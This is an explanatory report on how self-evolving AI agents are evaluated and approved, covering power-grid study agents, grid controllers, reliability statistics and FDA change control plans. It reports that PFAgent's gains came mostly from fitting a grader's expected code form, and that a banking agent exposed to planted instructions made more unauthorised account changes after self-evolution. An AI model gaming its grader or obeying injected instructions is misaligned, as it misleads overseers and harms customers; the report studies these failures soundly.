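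Developers can check that simulated traffic has the same speeds, gaps and braking as recorded traffic. This check is necessary, but the recordings mostly show how people react to other human drivers, and new software may drive in ways those people rarely encountered. A stronger check is to run several versions of the software both in the simulator and on a test track or public road, to see whether the simulator predicts which version does better and by how much. A good match applies only to the kinds of driving those versions did. If a self-evolving car learns a new manoeuvre, its developer has to check again that simulated drivers respond to it as real ones do.

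## How are self-evolving agents tested for power grids?

A program can check much of a grid agent's work by recalculating the network, often in seconds. But so far, the agents that learn from their mistakes are tools for engineering studies, and the AI systems operators use in control rooms don't appear to change themselves.

### Power flow, voltage limits and the N-1 rule

A power-flow calculation starts from a model of the network, the demand at each point and the output of each generator. It works out the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) and the power on every line at one moment. The engineer then looks for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) allows voltages to be up to 5% above or below their nominal value in normal conditions and up to 10% after a failure.

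Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two identical lines supply a town that needs 120 megawatts (MW), and each can carry 100 MW. With both in service, each carries 60 MW and the power flow shows no overload. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 MW and overloads, so the grid fails the N-1 test. Engineers run the test by repeating the power flow with each element removed in turn.

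Power flow calculations describe a grid in a steady state. After a fault, generators can fall out of step with each other within seconds, and only a simulation that follows the grid through time will show this. *AgentiGrid* (2026) describes an agent that can run such simulations.

The right test for an AI system depends on its job:

- Study assistants set up and run calculations for engineers, for example to find out whether a wind farm can connect at a certain bus. A program can check many of their results.
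- Forecasting models predict demand or the output of wind and solar farms. Researchers can test them by replaying old data.
- Control systems recommend or take actions, such as switching lines. Testing them requires a simulator that recalculates the network after each action, and eventually trials with operators.

### PFAgent: from a failure to a rule

PFAgent is a study assistant that She, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PFAgent*, describe as self-evolving. It learns as follows:

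1. An engineer asks for a study in ordinary language. A language model writes code for ANDES, an open-source grid simulator, with help from the ANDES manual, and the simulator calculates the results.
2. Before release, a grading program scores the agent's work on a set of practice conversations. After release, users can flag an error and note its cause.
3. The system compares each failure with a library of signatures. A signature is three lists of text patterns, for the request, the error message and the person's description of the problem. A match with any one pattern is enough.
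4. Each signature leads to one or more "constraint packs". A pack contains sentences to add to the model's prompt, such as how to take a line out of service in ANDES, and phrases that the agent should recognise in requests.
5. The system saves the active packs in a file and loads it at the start of every later session. The model's weights stay the same.

People are involved at several points. Users judge whether an answer was wrong, and She and colleagues recommend that developers work out whether a cluster of failures comes from the model, the surrounding software or the grader. People also seem to prepare the fixes that the system chooses from, since the paper describes no step in which the system invents a new signature. When the system merges two files of lessons, it keeps every rule from both, so a rule that stops being useful, perhaps after an ANDES update, could stay in the prompt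 until someone removes it.

The grader scores each request in a conversation on six measures:

| Measure | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 10 | The answer contains exactly one block of code |
| Grounding | 25 | The code contains the expected ANDES commands |
| Continuity | 15 | Changes from earlier requests are still in the code |
| Execution | 20 | The code runs without an error |
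| Semantic consistency | 25 | The results match a separate calculation to within 0.0001 |
| Output quality | 5 | Any plot the user asked for exists under the right name |

A request passes only if the agent gets full marks on every measure. Format, grounding and continuity together make up half the points, and they depend on how the agent writes its code rather than what the code calculates.

She and colleagues tested PFAgent on four small networks, including the IEEE 14-bus and 39-bus systems, which researchers commonly use. Each scenario had three requests, for example to run a base case, raise demand and then remove a line. On the first 100 scenarios, a general language model passed none and a version with extra training on ANDES passed 58. Both versions that could look things up in the manual passed all 100.

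The test of self-evolution used a larger set of 164 scenarios. The agent passed 100 of them before it updated its rules and all 164 afterwards. Its average score before the update was already 99.14 out of 100, so it had little room to improve. Nearly all the failures came on the third request, in tasks that involved removing a line, where the agent had used a command that was "semantically correct" but didn't match the grader's pattern. The 64 failed requests lost an average of about 7 points out of 100, and the calculated results were apparently right in nearly all of them.

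Most of the measured gain came from learning the form of code that the grader wanted. The rules also came from failures on the same 164 scenarios, so the rerun shows that they broke nothing in that set, but not whether they help with new requests. A better test would run new scenarios with and without the learned rules and score only the calculated results. She and colleagues report no results from real users' feedback.

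### Two other study agents with memories

Shamseldein's Grid-Mind assesses whether a new generator or load can connect to the grid. A language model reads Grid-Mind's failed conversations and writes short lessons, which go into later prompts. Shamseldein kept the 50 benchmark scenarios separate from the 56 used for the lessons, a precaution that PFAgent's test lacked. But there is no matching run without the lessons. Two runs on the 56 scenarios passed 49 and 55 of them, so a before-and-after comparison would need several runs of each version.

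The clearest gain in that study came from a rule Shamseldein wrote into the software, which makes the agent ask for missing details instead of guessing. The rule raised accuracy on 15 incomplete requests from 13% to 100%.

*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes a system whose memory holds facts, skills and past experiences. The agents revise this memory as they work, but a person must approve any change that would affect colleagues. The study agent scored 99.9% on 519 tasks, and two rivals each scored 99.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the memory's effect, and the scores were so close to the maximum that these tasks could hardly show a benefit from the memory.

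### The case for checking by execution

Trashchenkov's Power Systems Agent Benchmark argues that a program can judge much of an engineer's work without an expert. The program scores only the agent's decision, not its explanation. In a microgrid task, for example, the agent schedules generators and a battery. A schedule that leaves demand unmet or overcharges the battery scores 0. Among schedules that work, the cheapest scores 1 and the others score less.

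Such a check can catch a confidently stated mistake that a reader might miss. When Shamseldein asked how much load one bus could take, the language model DeepSeek-R1 made up a figure of about 127 MW without running a calculation. The calculated limit was 3.9 MW.

Trashchenkov's benchmark can also generate new tasks with very little effort. A program changes the numbers in a public task, such as the network's parameters or the location of a fault, and keeps the new task only if a reference solver can solve it. The program produced 328 variants, eight for each of the 41 kinds of task.

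In June 2026, three agents averaged 0.95 to 0.97 on the public tasks and 0.97 to 1.00 on new ones, so they showed no sign of having memorised the public answers. The tasks are too easy to separate the best agents. Smaller or cheaper models scored between 0.44 and 0.93, depending partly on the software around them, so they have more room to improve and are better suited to testing whether experience helps.

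The grading program can be wrong too. On one task, the agents had to find the damaged section of a line from indicators that light up when a fault current passes. All three named the same section, but the program marked them wrong because it mistakenly expected a signal from an indicator that the current would never have reached. The benchmark's checks missed the error because the reference solver used the same code. A self-evolving agent could have learned the wrong answer from this program, and an audit with the same grader wouldn't have exposed it.

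This mistake was found because capable agents gave the same answer and the evidence supported it. Trashchenkov recommends suspecting a fault in the benchmark whenever every agent fails a task in the same way. This method works less well on hard tasks, where every agent may be wrong.

### What the solver takes for granted

A solver checks a plan against a model of the grid, using a scenario and a goal that people chose. Suppose the town with two lines now needs only 95 MW, and the model gives each line a capacity of 100 MW. The plan passes the N-1 test because either modelled line can supply the town alone. But if hot, still weather has cut each line's real capacity to 90 MW, the solver will approve a plan that could overload one line if the other fails.

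An engineer may also test the wrong scenario, such as a winter evening when the greater danger is a summer afternoon with one line already out for repairs. If a storm has cut off a hospital and a factory that need the same amount of power, a solver can confirm that there is enough for either one, but somebody still has to decide which to reconnect first.

Huang and colleagues' scoring deals with part of this problem. An answer gets a "strict pass" only if the agent's records show that it ran the required study on the required state of the grid, so a correct number from a study of the wrong state doesn't count. But each benchmark task already determines the right study and state, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them is the harder part of an engineer's work.

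Learning from a solver could make errors in the grid model more dangerous. The cheapest plan often runs a line close to its limit, so an agent that gets better at finding cheap plans will rely more on that limit being correct.

### Replaying demand and weather in Grid2Op

A study usually covers a few chosen moments, but an operator has to keep the grid running all day. Grid2Op is a simulator for testing controllers over longer periods. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions on keeping a grid running over time. The French grid operator RTE and its partners held them every year from 2019 to 2023.

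At each step, the simulator reads the demand and available generation from stored data, lets the controller act, and recalculates the power flow. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, which pushes its power onto other lines. The run ends early if the grid collapses.

This arrangement avoids the main problem with replaying medical records. Switching a line doesn't change the weather and barely changes demand, so past data can supply both while the simulator calculates the effects of the controller's actions. It works less well where customers respond to prices or a neighbouring operator would react to the switching.

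Controllers now do very well on a small grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested them on a 14-bus network in runs of 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step. The grid lasted for an average of 10.5% of the run with no controller and 98.4% with the best one, which looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. None of the test scenarios were used in training. But the 98.4% is an average of the best result from each of four training runs, so it's probably a little too high.

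Real transmission networks have thousands of buses, and the number of possible switching combinations grows very quickly with size. Survival is also a weaker standard than N-1. A grid can get through a four-week scenario even if the loss of one line would have collapsed it at any point, as long as that line never fails. In Zetto and colleagues' tests, a controller with 203 possible actions learned faster and more steadily than one restricted to 82 by an N-1 filter.

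*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) stops each run after 200 steps, or about 17 hours at five minutes a step, so its survival figures aren't comparable with those from four-week runs.

These controllers learn by trial and error in the simulator. Zetto and colleagues' search-based controllers trained for about 40 million steps, which would take 380 years on a real grid. Researchers then test a version that no longer changes, so the results show how well a finished controller works but not whether it could safely keep learning in use. Researchers could also use Grid2Op to help test that by running a learning copy and a frozen copy through the same simulated years as new solar farms connect, then repeating the comparison on many separate histories.

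### Trials with operators

When a controller only gives advice, the result also depends on how the operator responds. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates an assistant based on the controller that won the 2022 competition. The assistant suggests switching actions in under a second, checks them for N-1 safety and leaves the decision to the operator. That is fast enough for a control room, but it doesn't show whether operators would make better decisions with its help.

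AI4REALNET, a European research project, has designed a broader test for AI in electricity, rail and air traffic control. The test has 62 measures and 12 scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust in the system. Its simulated failures and cyberattacks could show whether people notice when the AI's advice is wrong. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* covers the project up to September 2025 and describes these procedures, but gives no results from trials with operators. In February 2026, the project was still testing its code and planned to combine the parts at RTE in April (AI4REALNET, 2026).

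### Which systems are in use?

Several grid operators have moved AI tools beyond the laboratory:

| System | User | What it does | Who decides? | Does it change itself in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT, Netherlands | Suggests switching to relieve overloaded lines | Operators | No sign of it |
| AI Genie | California ISO | Reviews requests to take equipment out of service | Human reviewers | No sign of it |
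| Optimizer Autopilot | Swissgrid, Switzerland | Activates reserve power to balance the grid | The software, with regular human checks | No sign of it; staff improve it |

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes TenneT's system as an optimisation tool for planning up to a day ahead. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the system showed simple switching could cut line congestion by 10–20%, but that it covered only eight substations.

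Each night, the California system analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, who works for OATI, the company that built the system. Analysts take about 40 hours to review a day's requests, so the speed is useful, but Khuhro doesn't report how many dangerous outages the system misses. Khuhro also describes a 2026 industry panel that favoured using operators' feedback to plan improvements and opposed continuously retraining a model on the live grid.

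Swissgrid's Autopilot has the most autonomy because it acts without waiting for approval. It predicts the gap between supply and demand and activates the cheapest offers of reserve power. Swissgrid (2026) reports that operators hardly used an earlier, advice-only version, partly because using it took too much time, and that interns helped increase its use. The automatic version went into operation between January and May 2025.

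The results look good, but they don't isolate the Autopilot's effect. In a January 2026 press release, Swissgrid reported 22% fewer activations of one type of reserve in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. Swissgrid credits the Autopilot with only part of the fall, and solar forecasts had also improved. Procurement costs fell from 684.5 million to 462.6 million francs, according to Swissgrid's annual results, again for several reasons. Switching between the Autopilot and the operators' usual practice on randomly chosen days would measure its effect much more reliably.

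No grid operator appears to have reported a pilot in which an AI system rewrote its own rules or memory while helping to run the grid. Evaluating such a pilot would require good records, but an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. With a self-evolving system, they would also need to know which rules were in its memory when it acted.

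## Why is such evidence hard to collect, and how long does it stay valid?

Serious failures are usually rare, so showing that a system avoids them can take thousands of cases. A self-evolving system may change many times before it has handled that many, and the earlier cases may be weak evidence about the current version.

### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each case and the cases are independent. The chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after *n* cases without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

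| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 1,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the 1-in-10,000 claim would then need about 47,000 cases. Even after engineers fix the fault, they may have to establish how often the repaired program fails (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026).

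The tests that agents run on their own changes are far smaller. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent keeps a new rule for booking return flights after 16 test cases without a failure. Without other evidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. That rate may be tolerable for a flight booking that the customer can check, but not for a drug dose.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that correlated test cases support less confidence than independent ones. The same is true of robot trials that begin from the same starting position.

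### When does old evidence still count?

Suppose the system updates itself every month and each update restarts the count of cases. At 1,000 cases a month, no version can support an upper bound on its failure rate below 3 in 1,000, even if the system runs for decades without a failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 failure-free cases every month.

The old cases would count in full if each version were certain to fail no more often than the one before. Thirty months without a failure would then support the 1-in-10,000 claim for the latest version, because if its failure rate were higher, every earlier version's would have been too. But much of the purpose of the tests was to establish that new versions don't fail more often.

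Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence counts when an assessor believes only that things have probably not got worse. In their example, a driverless car has driven through the winter and now faces the summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence that the car meets the target from 84% to about 90%, and further winter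 driving adds little.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Weather records can support the belief that summer is safer, but an update needs its own tests to support the belief that it is no worse than the software it replaces.

Restarting the count after a failure can also be less cautious than it looks, because it discards the failure, which is evidence about how reliable this developer's versions tend to be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that an assessor might think it conservative to fix the fault and start again from zero.

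Comparisons between versions go out of date too. Once an agent adopts an update, its stored results describe the previous version, so *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires new runs of both the current agent and the next candidate. Running each five times on 100 tasks takes 1,000 complete runs per update, and experts may also need hours to grade them.

### Late, restricted and missing outcomes

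*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a blood test for early cancer. Researchers check each result by seeing whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If the developer updated the test every month, it would have released 30 newer versions by the time the first version's results were complete.

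Because of privacy rules, the model that researchers test may not be the one that people use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a model, developed inside a secure computing environment, that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. The researchers could export their code and summary results, but not the trained model, because it might reveal patients' data. Public Health Scotland therefore used a retrained copy. The team could not reproduce the training exactly, so it checked that the copy's accuracy and calibration were similar. This check is manageable for one release but would be a heavy burden if the model changed every week.

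Many failures also never reach the records. If staff report only a fifth of them, 30,000 cases without a report support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Even careful logs can be incomplete. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) examines 118 logged failures of AI coding agents. In 71 of them, it was unclear whether the fix held, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends assuming the least favourable possibility when records don't show which kind of failure occurred. This assumption lowers the confidence that the same mileage can support.

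### When advice changes the outcome

Vaid and colleagues' simulation showed that a medical model can get worse when it retrains on outcomes that its own warnings have changed. Those outcomes also distort any evaluation of the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with treatment that prevents half the expected cases. Only 20 patients develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to have overstated the risk twofold. If it then learns to predict 20%, doctors may withhold treatment from patients who need it.

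A harmful model can look accurate for a similar reason. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will die even with intensive treatment, so doctors withhold that treatment. More of the patients then die, which makes the prediction seem correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies when a model can do this kind of harm without any loss of measured accuracy. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that the prediction and the treatment could keep reinforcing each other in a system that learns continuously.

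Withholding the advice for a random sample of patients would show what happens without it, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe the advice helps. Researchers can instead record the treatments and adjust for them, but this again requires the assumptions of off-policy evaluation, including no hidden confounding. Replacing the model doesn't remove the problem either. Scottish family doctors already see an earlier version's predictions of emergency admission and may act on them, so its successor learns partly from outcomes that those predictions may have changed.

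### A banking agent that improved on average

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, tested what happens to an agent's mistakes when it learns from experience. The agent, running on Qwen 3.7 Flash, practised harmless tasks in a simulated bank. Li and Zhu then froze what it had learned and tested it on new variants of the tasks. They ran this procedure three times for each of three learning methods. Before the experiment, they checked the benchmark and found that 4 of its 16 success tests were faulty, including one that accepted any answer.

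With SkillOpt, a method that writes and revises a skill document, the number of tasks done correctly rose from 100 to 113 out of 135 (0.741 to 0.837). This net increase combined 23 gains (tasks that went from failure to success) with 10 regressions (the reverse). Some of the regressions were probably due to chance. When Li and Zhu compared runs of the unchanged agent with each other, 10 of 135 comparisons disagreed, so noise alone might produce about five apparent gains and five apparent regressions.

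The average weights every task equally. If a regression is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a gain is helpful, this update did more harm than good. That could easily happen in a bank, where a gain may save a customer a few minutes while a regression may send money to the wrong account.

The average also leaves out unwanted actions. In separate tests, some of the data available to the agent contained instructions meant to mislead it. The share of runs with an unauthorised change to an account, such as a transfer, rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. The agent had learned to look at more records before acting, which probably helped with ordinary tasks but also exposed it to more untrusted text. Both figures are high because the agent had no defences, so they don't predict losses at a real bank. The share rose in all three repetitions, though by only 0.7 percentage points in one.

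Performance could improve without this problem. With ReasoningBank, which stores lessons in memory, the agent completed 85.9% of the tasks correctly, with 25 gains and 9 regressions. The unauthorised share was 59.5%, close to its starting value.

A good safety score can be just as misleading as a good average. The third method, Agent Workflow Memory, led the agent to write its actions in a format that the banking software couldn't execute, and the agent took no action in 70% of runs. The unauthorised share fell to 0.217, but the share of tasks done correctly also fell, to 0.319. When Li and Zhu removed the incompatible formatting, the unauthorised share rose to 0.714 and the share of tasks done correctly rose to 0.756.

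SkillOpt's agent improved on average but became worse at avoiding one serious kind of failure, so a claim that an updated agent is "no worse than before" has to hold for the particular failure in question. Before clearing an update, a bank would therefore need separate limits on regressions and unauthorised actions, and a check that the agent is doing its work. The audit covers only one model and one round of learning, but it shows the risk of relying on evidence collected before an update.

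### Renewing the evidence after an update

A fixed regression set is the check that takes the least work. Developers keep a list of cases that the system must still get right and rerun it after every change. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that experts add a case after each failure and never remove one, and that the agent be required to obey safety rules in all three to five repeats of a case. These repeats catch frequent faults better than rare ones. An agent that breaks a rule 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five repeats.

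The method relies on future failures resembling past ones, and keeping the test set relevant takes work. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its test set every 50 rounds. By the end, the tests covered only 78% of the behaviours they had protected at the start, or 91% when the system had to carry its critical tests forward. Some test sets are also very small. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays at most five past sessions and describes the result as "not a certificate of causation".

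Small losses can also build up across updates that each pass. Suppose a hospital accepts an update if it improves one measure and lowers sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model detects, by no more than one percentage point. Ten such updates could lower sensitivity by ten points. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In their simulations, simple approval rules regularly allowed it, while rules that limited bad approvals over the whole sequence controlled it and still approved most useful updates. These rules assume that the patients and the data source don't change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the error limits of such tests no longer hold if they do.

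Shadow mode tests an update on current cases without exposing anyone to its advice, and the results are often disappointing. In *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 study of 12 models that predict laboratory results, accuracy (AUROC) was generally several percentage points lower in shadow mode than on past records. One possible reason was that some archived data weren't available at the moment of prediction. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an English hospital trust ran a chest X-ray system in shadow mode first and used the results to set it up and prepare its safety case.

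Shadow mode takes time and requires someone to check the outputs, and even a thousand cases without an error support an upper bound of only 3 in 1,000 on the error rate. It also can't show how staff would respond to the advice, and according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it can't directly establish savings in pathologists' workload. For an agent that takes several steps, only the first disagreement with the staff is a fair test, because everything after that follows from what the staff did.

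In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of real cases before it handles the rest. This limits the harm a fault can do, but it also slows the collection of evidence. If 5% of 1,000 monthly cases go to the new version, a fault that affects 1 case in 500 will take ten months on average to appear. The method also assumes that the early cases resemble the later ones, which is not true if a hospital starts with its simplest patients.

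Rollback returns the system to an earlier version, so it helps only if someone notices the problem and the damage is reversible. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a draft review, says that a rollback must restore the agent's memory as well as its code. Restoring the memory also erases useful lessons learned since. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that restoring a robot's old policy can't repair a worn part or restore a surface's friction. Such controls may also reduce performance. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a system with compatibility checks and rollback may have completed fewer tasks than one without them, but 15 paired runs were too few to be sure.

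### Tests that survive repeated looks

Developers like to check results as they come in and stop when the new version looks better. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check is another chance to mistake noise for improvement. *PACE* avoids this with a test based on betting. The score starts at 1, and both versions attempt the same tasks. The tester multiplies the score by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and halves it whenever only the old one does. The loop accepts the new version if the score reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

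Eight straight wins are enough to reach a score of 20. SkillOpt's 23 gains and 10 regressions would leave the score at about 11, though it would have reached 20 earlier in some orders. ReasoningBank's 25 gains and 9 regressions would leave it at 49. These figures are only illustrative, since Li and Zhu's runs repeat the same 15 kinds of task. The test counts only task success, so neither score would reflect the unauthorised changes.

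In experiments with small language models where no change was a real improvement, a rule that accepted every higher-scoring change accepted 13 to 21 per run, while the betting test accepted almost none. In another experiment, the betting test needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. But its 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each update separately, so it could accept about five of 100 useless updates. Its guarantee also doesn't cover later proposals adapting to a reused test set.

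REUSE, the promotion rule that Sun and colleagues tested on forest data, covers the whole run. With 95% probability, every update it accepts is a real improvement. To achieve this, it divides a total error allowance *α* among all the comparisons that could arise. In round *t*, after *p* accepted updates and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

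where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways the *p* acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. It is there because even a yes or no reveals a little about the test set.

Suppose a system proposes one update a month and *α* is 5%. Then *δ* is 1.25% in the first month and, after three accepted updates, about 1 in 10 million in the twelfth. If half of *δ* goes to the test and half to estimating the size of the gain, an update that wins on every task where the versions differ needs 8 wins to pass the test in the first month and 25 in the twelfth.

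REUSE assumes that the test set is a fresh random sample of the work the system will face, and that the process proposing updates receives no information about the test set except the decision on each update. The first assumption fails if the patients change, and the second fails if an engineer reads the failed test cases and suggests a fix. Sun and colleagues also leave safety measures to future work, so a promoted update is better on the measured score but may be worse in other ways.

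### Should approval expire?

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that evidence generally counts as valid until someone declares a change to the system. But an agent with memory can behave differently after a month of use even though its software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Richard and colleagues argue that approval should become "a continuing act" that covers a narrow use, sets conditions under which the evidence expires, and names someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

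One way to notice that evidence is ageing is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly test it and the evolving version on the same sample of current cases. This means running two systems, and someone still has to judge which is right when they disagree. Richard and colleagues say that nobody has yet settled how much change should trigger a new test or a rollback. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 that mainly concern whether validity lasts.

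Two proposals show how evidence might expire. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), confidence in a safety claim rises slowly while the system runs without violations and falls immediately after one. *EvoBelief* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the agent, which stops using a learned rule when the remaining evidence no longer supports it but keeps a record of the rule in case new evidence supports it again.

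The main objection to continuing approval is that it does part of the testing on patients, customers and road users. Suppose an update causes serious harm in 1 case in 500. The update has about a 14% chance of passing 1,000 shadow cases without a failure. If the hospital then uses it for 1,000 patients a month and the harm takes three months to confirm, about 3,000 patients will receive its advice before staff confirm the first injury, and about six of them will be harmed. Those patients may not know that the hospital is still collecting evidence, and the developer benefits from that evidence.

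Refusing updates can also harm people. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that leaving a system unchanged may be the greater risk if it has a critical flaw or its surroundings have changed. Whether an early release is justified therefore depends on how dangerous the current version is, how quickly staff would detect harm and whether they could reverse it. A forecasting tool whose errors show up the next day is a much better candidate for early release than a cancer test whose errors take 30 months to appear.

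*Who Improves the Robot?* distinguishes accepting an update, which means keeping it as the basis for further development, from releasing it for physical operation. A developer can accept updates every day in a simulator or in shadow mode and release one every few months, after testing the complete system. The released version then stays the same long enough for the developer to collect evidence about it, but users wait longer for improvements.

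A time limit on approval protects people only if the system stops, or returns to an older approved version, when the approval expires. If operators can renew approval just by stating that they know of no failures, the renewal may reflect poor reporting more than safety.

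## What must be shown before a medical device or machine that changes may be sold?

Once a product is on sale, regulators usually either review each significant change before customers get it or approve a plan that lists the permitted changes and the tests each one must pass. Both approaches work better for products that a company updates occasionally than for devices that keep learning on their own.

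### The US change control plan

In the United States, a maker normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes under an authorised predetermined change control plan. The FDA had accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

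The current rules of thumb are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
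- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

A maker that follows its plan can release an update without another application. If the update misses a pass mark, the plan doesn't cover it. FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for software that outlines organs couldn't allow an update that makes it diagnose cancer.

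The agency separates tuning data, which the maker uses to choose between versions, from test data, which the maker keeps out of training and should generally get from other hospitals. This is close to the difference between a development signal and an audit.

### Following one device through its plan

Contour ProtégéAI+ outlines organs on CT and MR scans for radiotherapy planning, and staff check and correct the outlines. The FDA cleared version 2.0 with a change control plan on 27 March 2026. The clearance letter and the company's public summary appear in Innolitics' *Contour ProtégéAI+* (2026). The applicant was MIM Software. GE HealthCare (2026), which sells MIM Software's products, expects the plan to let it release new models faster.

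The plan allows five kinds of change. MIM may add new CT or MR models, add models for scans from certain radiotherapy machines, retrain models on better data, retrain them using a network design the FDA has already cleared, or retest existing CT models for use on scans from those machines.

After retraining, each organ's outline faces three tests and has to pass at least two:

| Test | Pass mark |
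|---|---|
| Distance | The average gap between the software's outline and the expert's is below 3 mm, and no worse than the last released model's by more than a set margin |
| Overlap | The Dice score is above a threshold for that organ, and no worse than the last released model's by more than a set margin |
| Users | Clinical users give an average rating of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means that correcting the outline takes less time than drawing it from scratch |

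The Dice score measures how far two outlines cover the same region:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of first outline + volume of second outline)

If the software and the expert each mark 10 cubic centimetres and their regions overlap by 8, the score is 0.8. For an organ the product hasn't outlined before, the threshold is 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, depending on the organ's size. For other organs, it depends on the product's published past performance.

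MIM also estimates how much editing the whole set of outlines would need and checks results by age, sex, scanner and other groups. It then sends the release notes to customers, who decide whether to install the update.

The procedure is clear and an outsider can check its numbers, but parts of it are lenient. MIM used a similar two-of-three rule for the 2026 clearance, comparing the software with an older product. The outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, got an average user rating of 2.6, below the required 3. It still qualified because it passed on distance and overlap. Human checking limits the danger but uses up some of the time the software is meant to save.

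Comparing each model with the last one released could let small losses build up, a problem that Feng, Emerson and Simon call bio-creep. In the 2026 tests, the margin for the Dice score was 0.1. If MIM kept that margin, three updates could each lose just under 0.1 and still pass the comparison. The fixed thresholds limit the total loss, provided MIM doesn't reset them to match newer and worse results. The FDA's rule for rival devices avoids this problem because a company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with a product like this must use the version from before any changes under the plan.

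Reusing the test images is another possible weakness. MIM used 189 test images from seven institutions and kept them separate from its training images, but the brain MR tests used images from only one institution. The public summary lists no requirement to use new test images each time the model is retrained, so the winner's curse could inflate the scores of later models.

### A device that learns in each hospital

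MIM decides when to release a new model, and every hospital that installs it gets the same one. The model does not change between releases. If a device learned by itself in each hospital, each hospital would soon have a different version.

The FDA's guidance allows for automatic updates, which it also calls "continuous learning", and for "local adaptations", which differ between hospitals or patients. The maker has to state which kind it wants, how often updates will happen and what local conditions justify a difference. The FDA promises only to consider plans with automatic updates, which it describes as more complex, and suggests that makers limit what the software may change.

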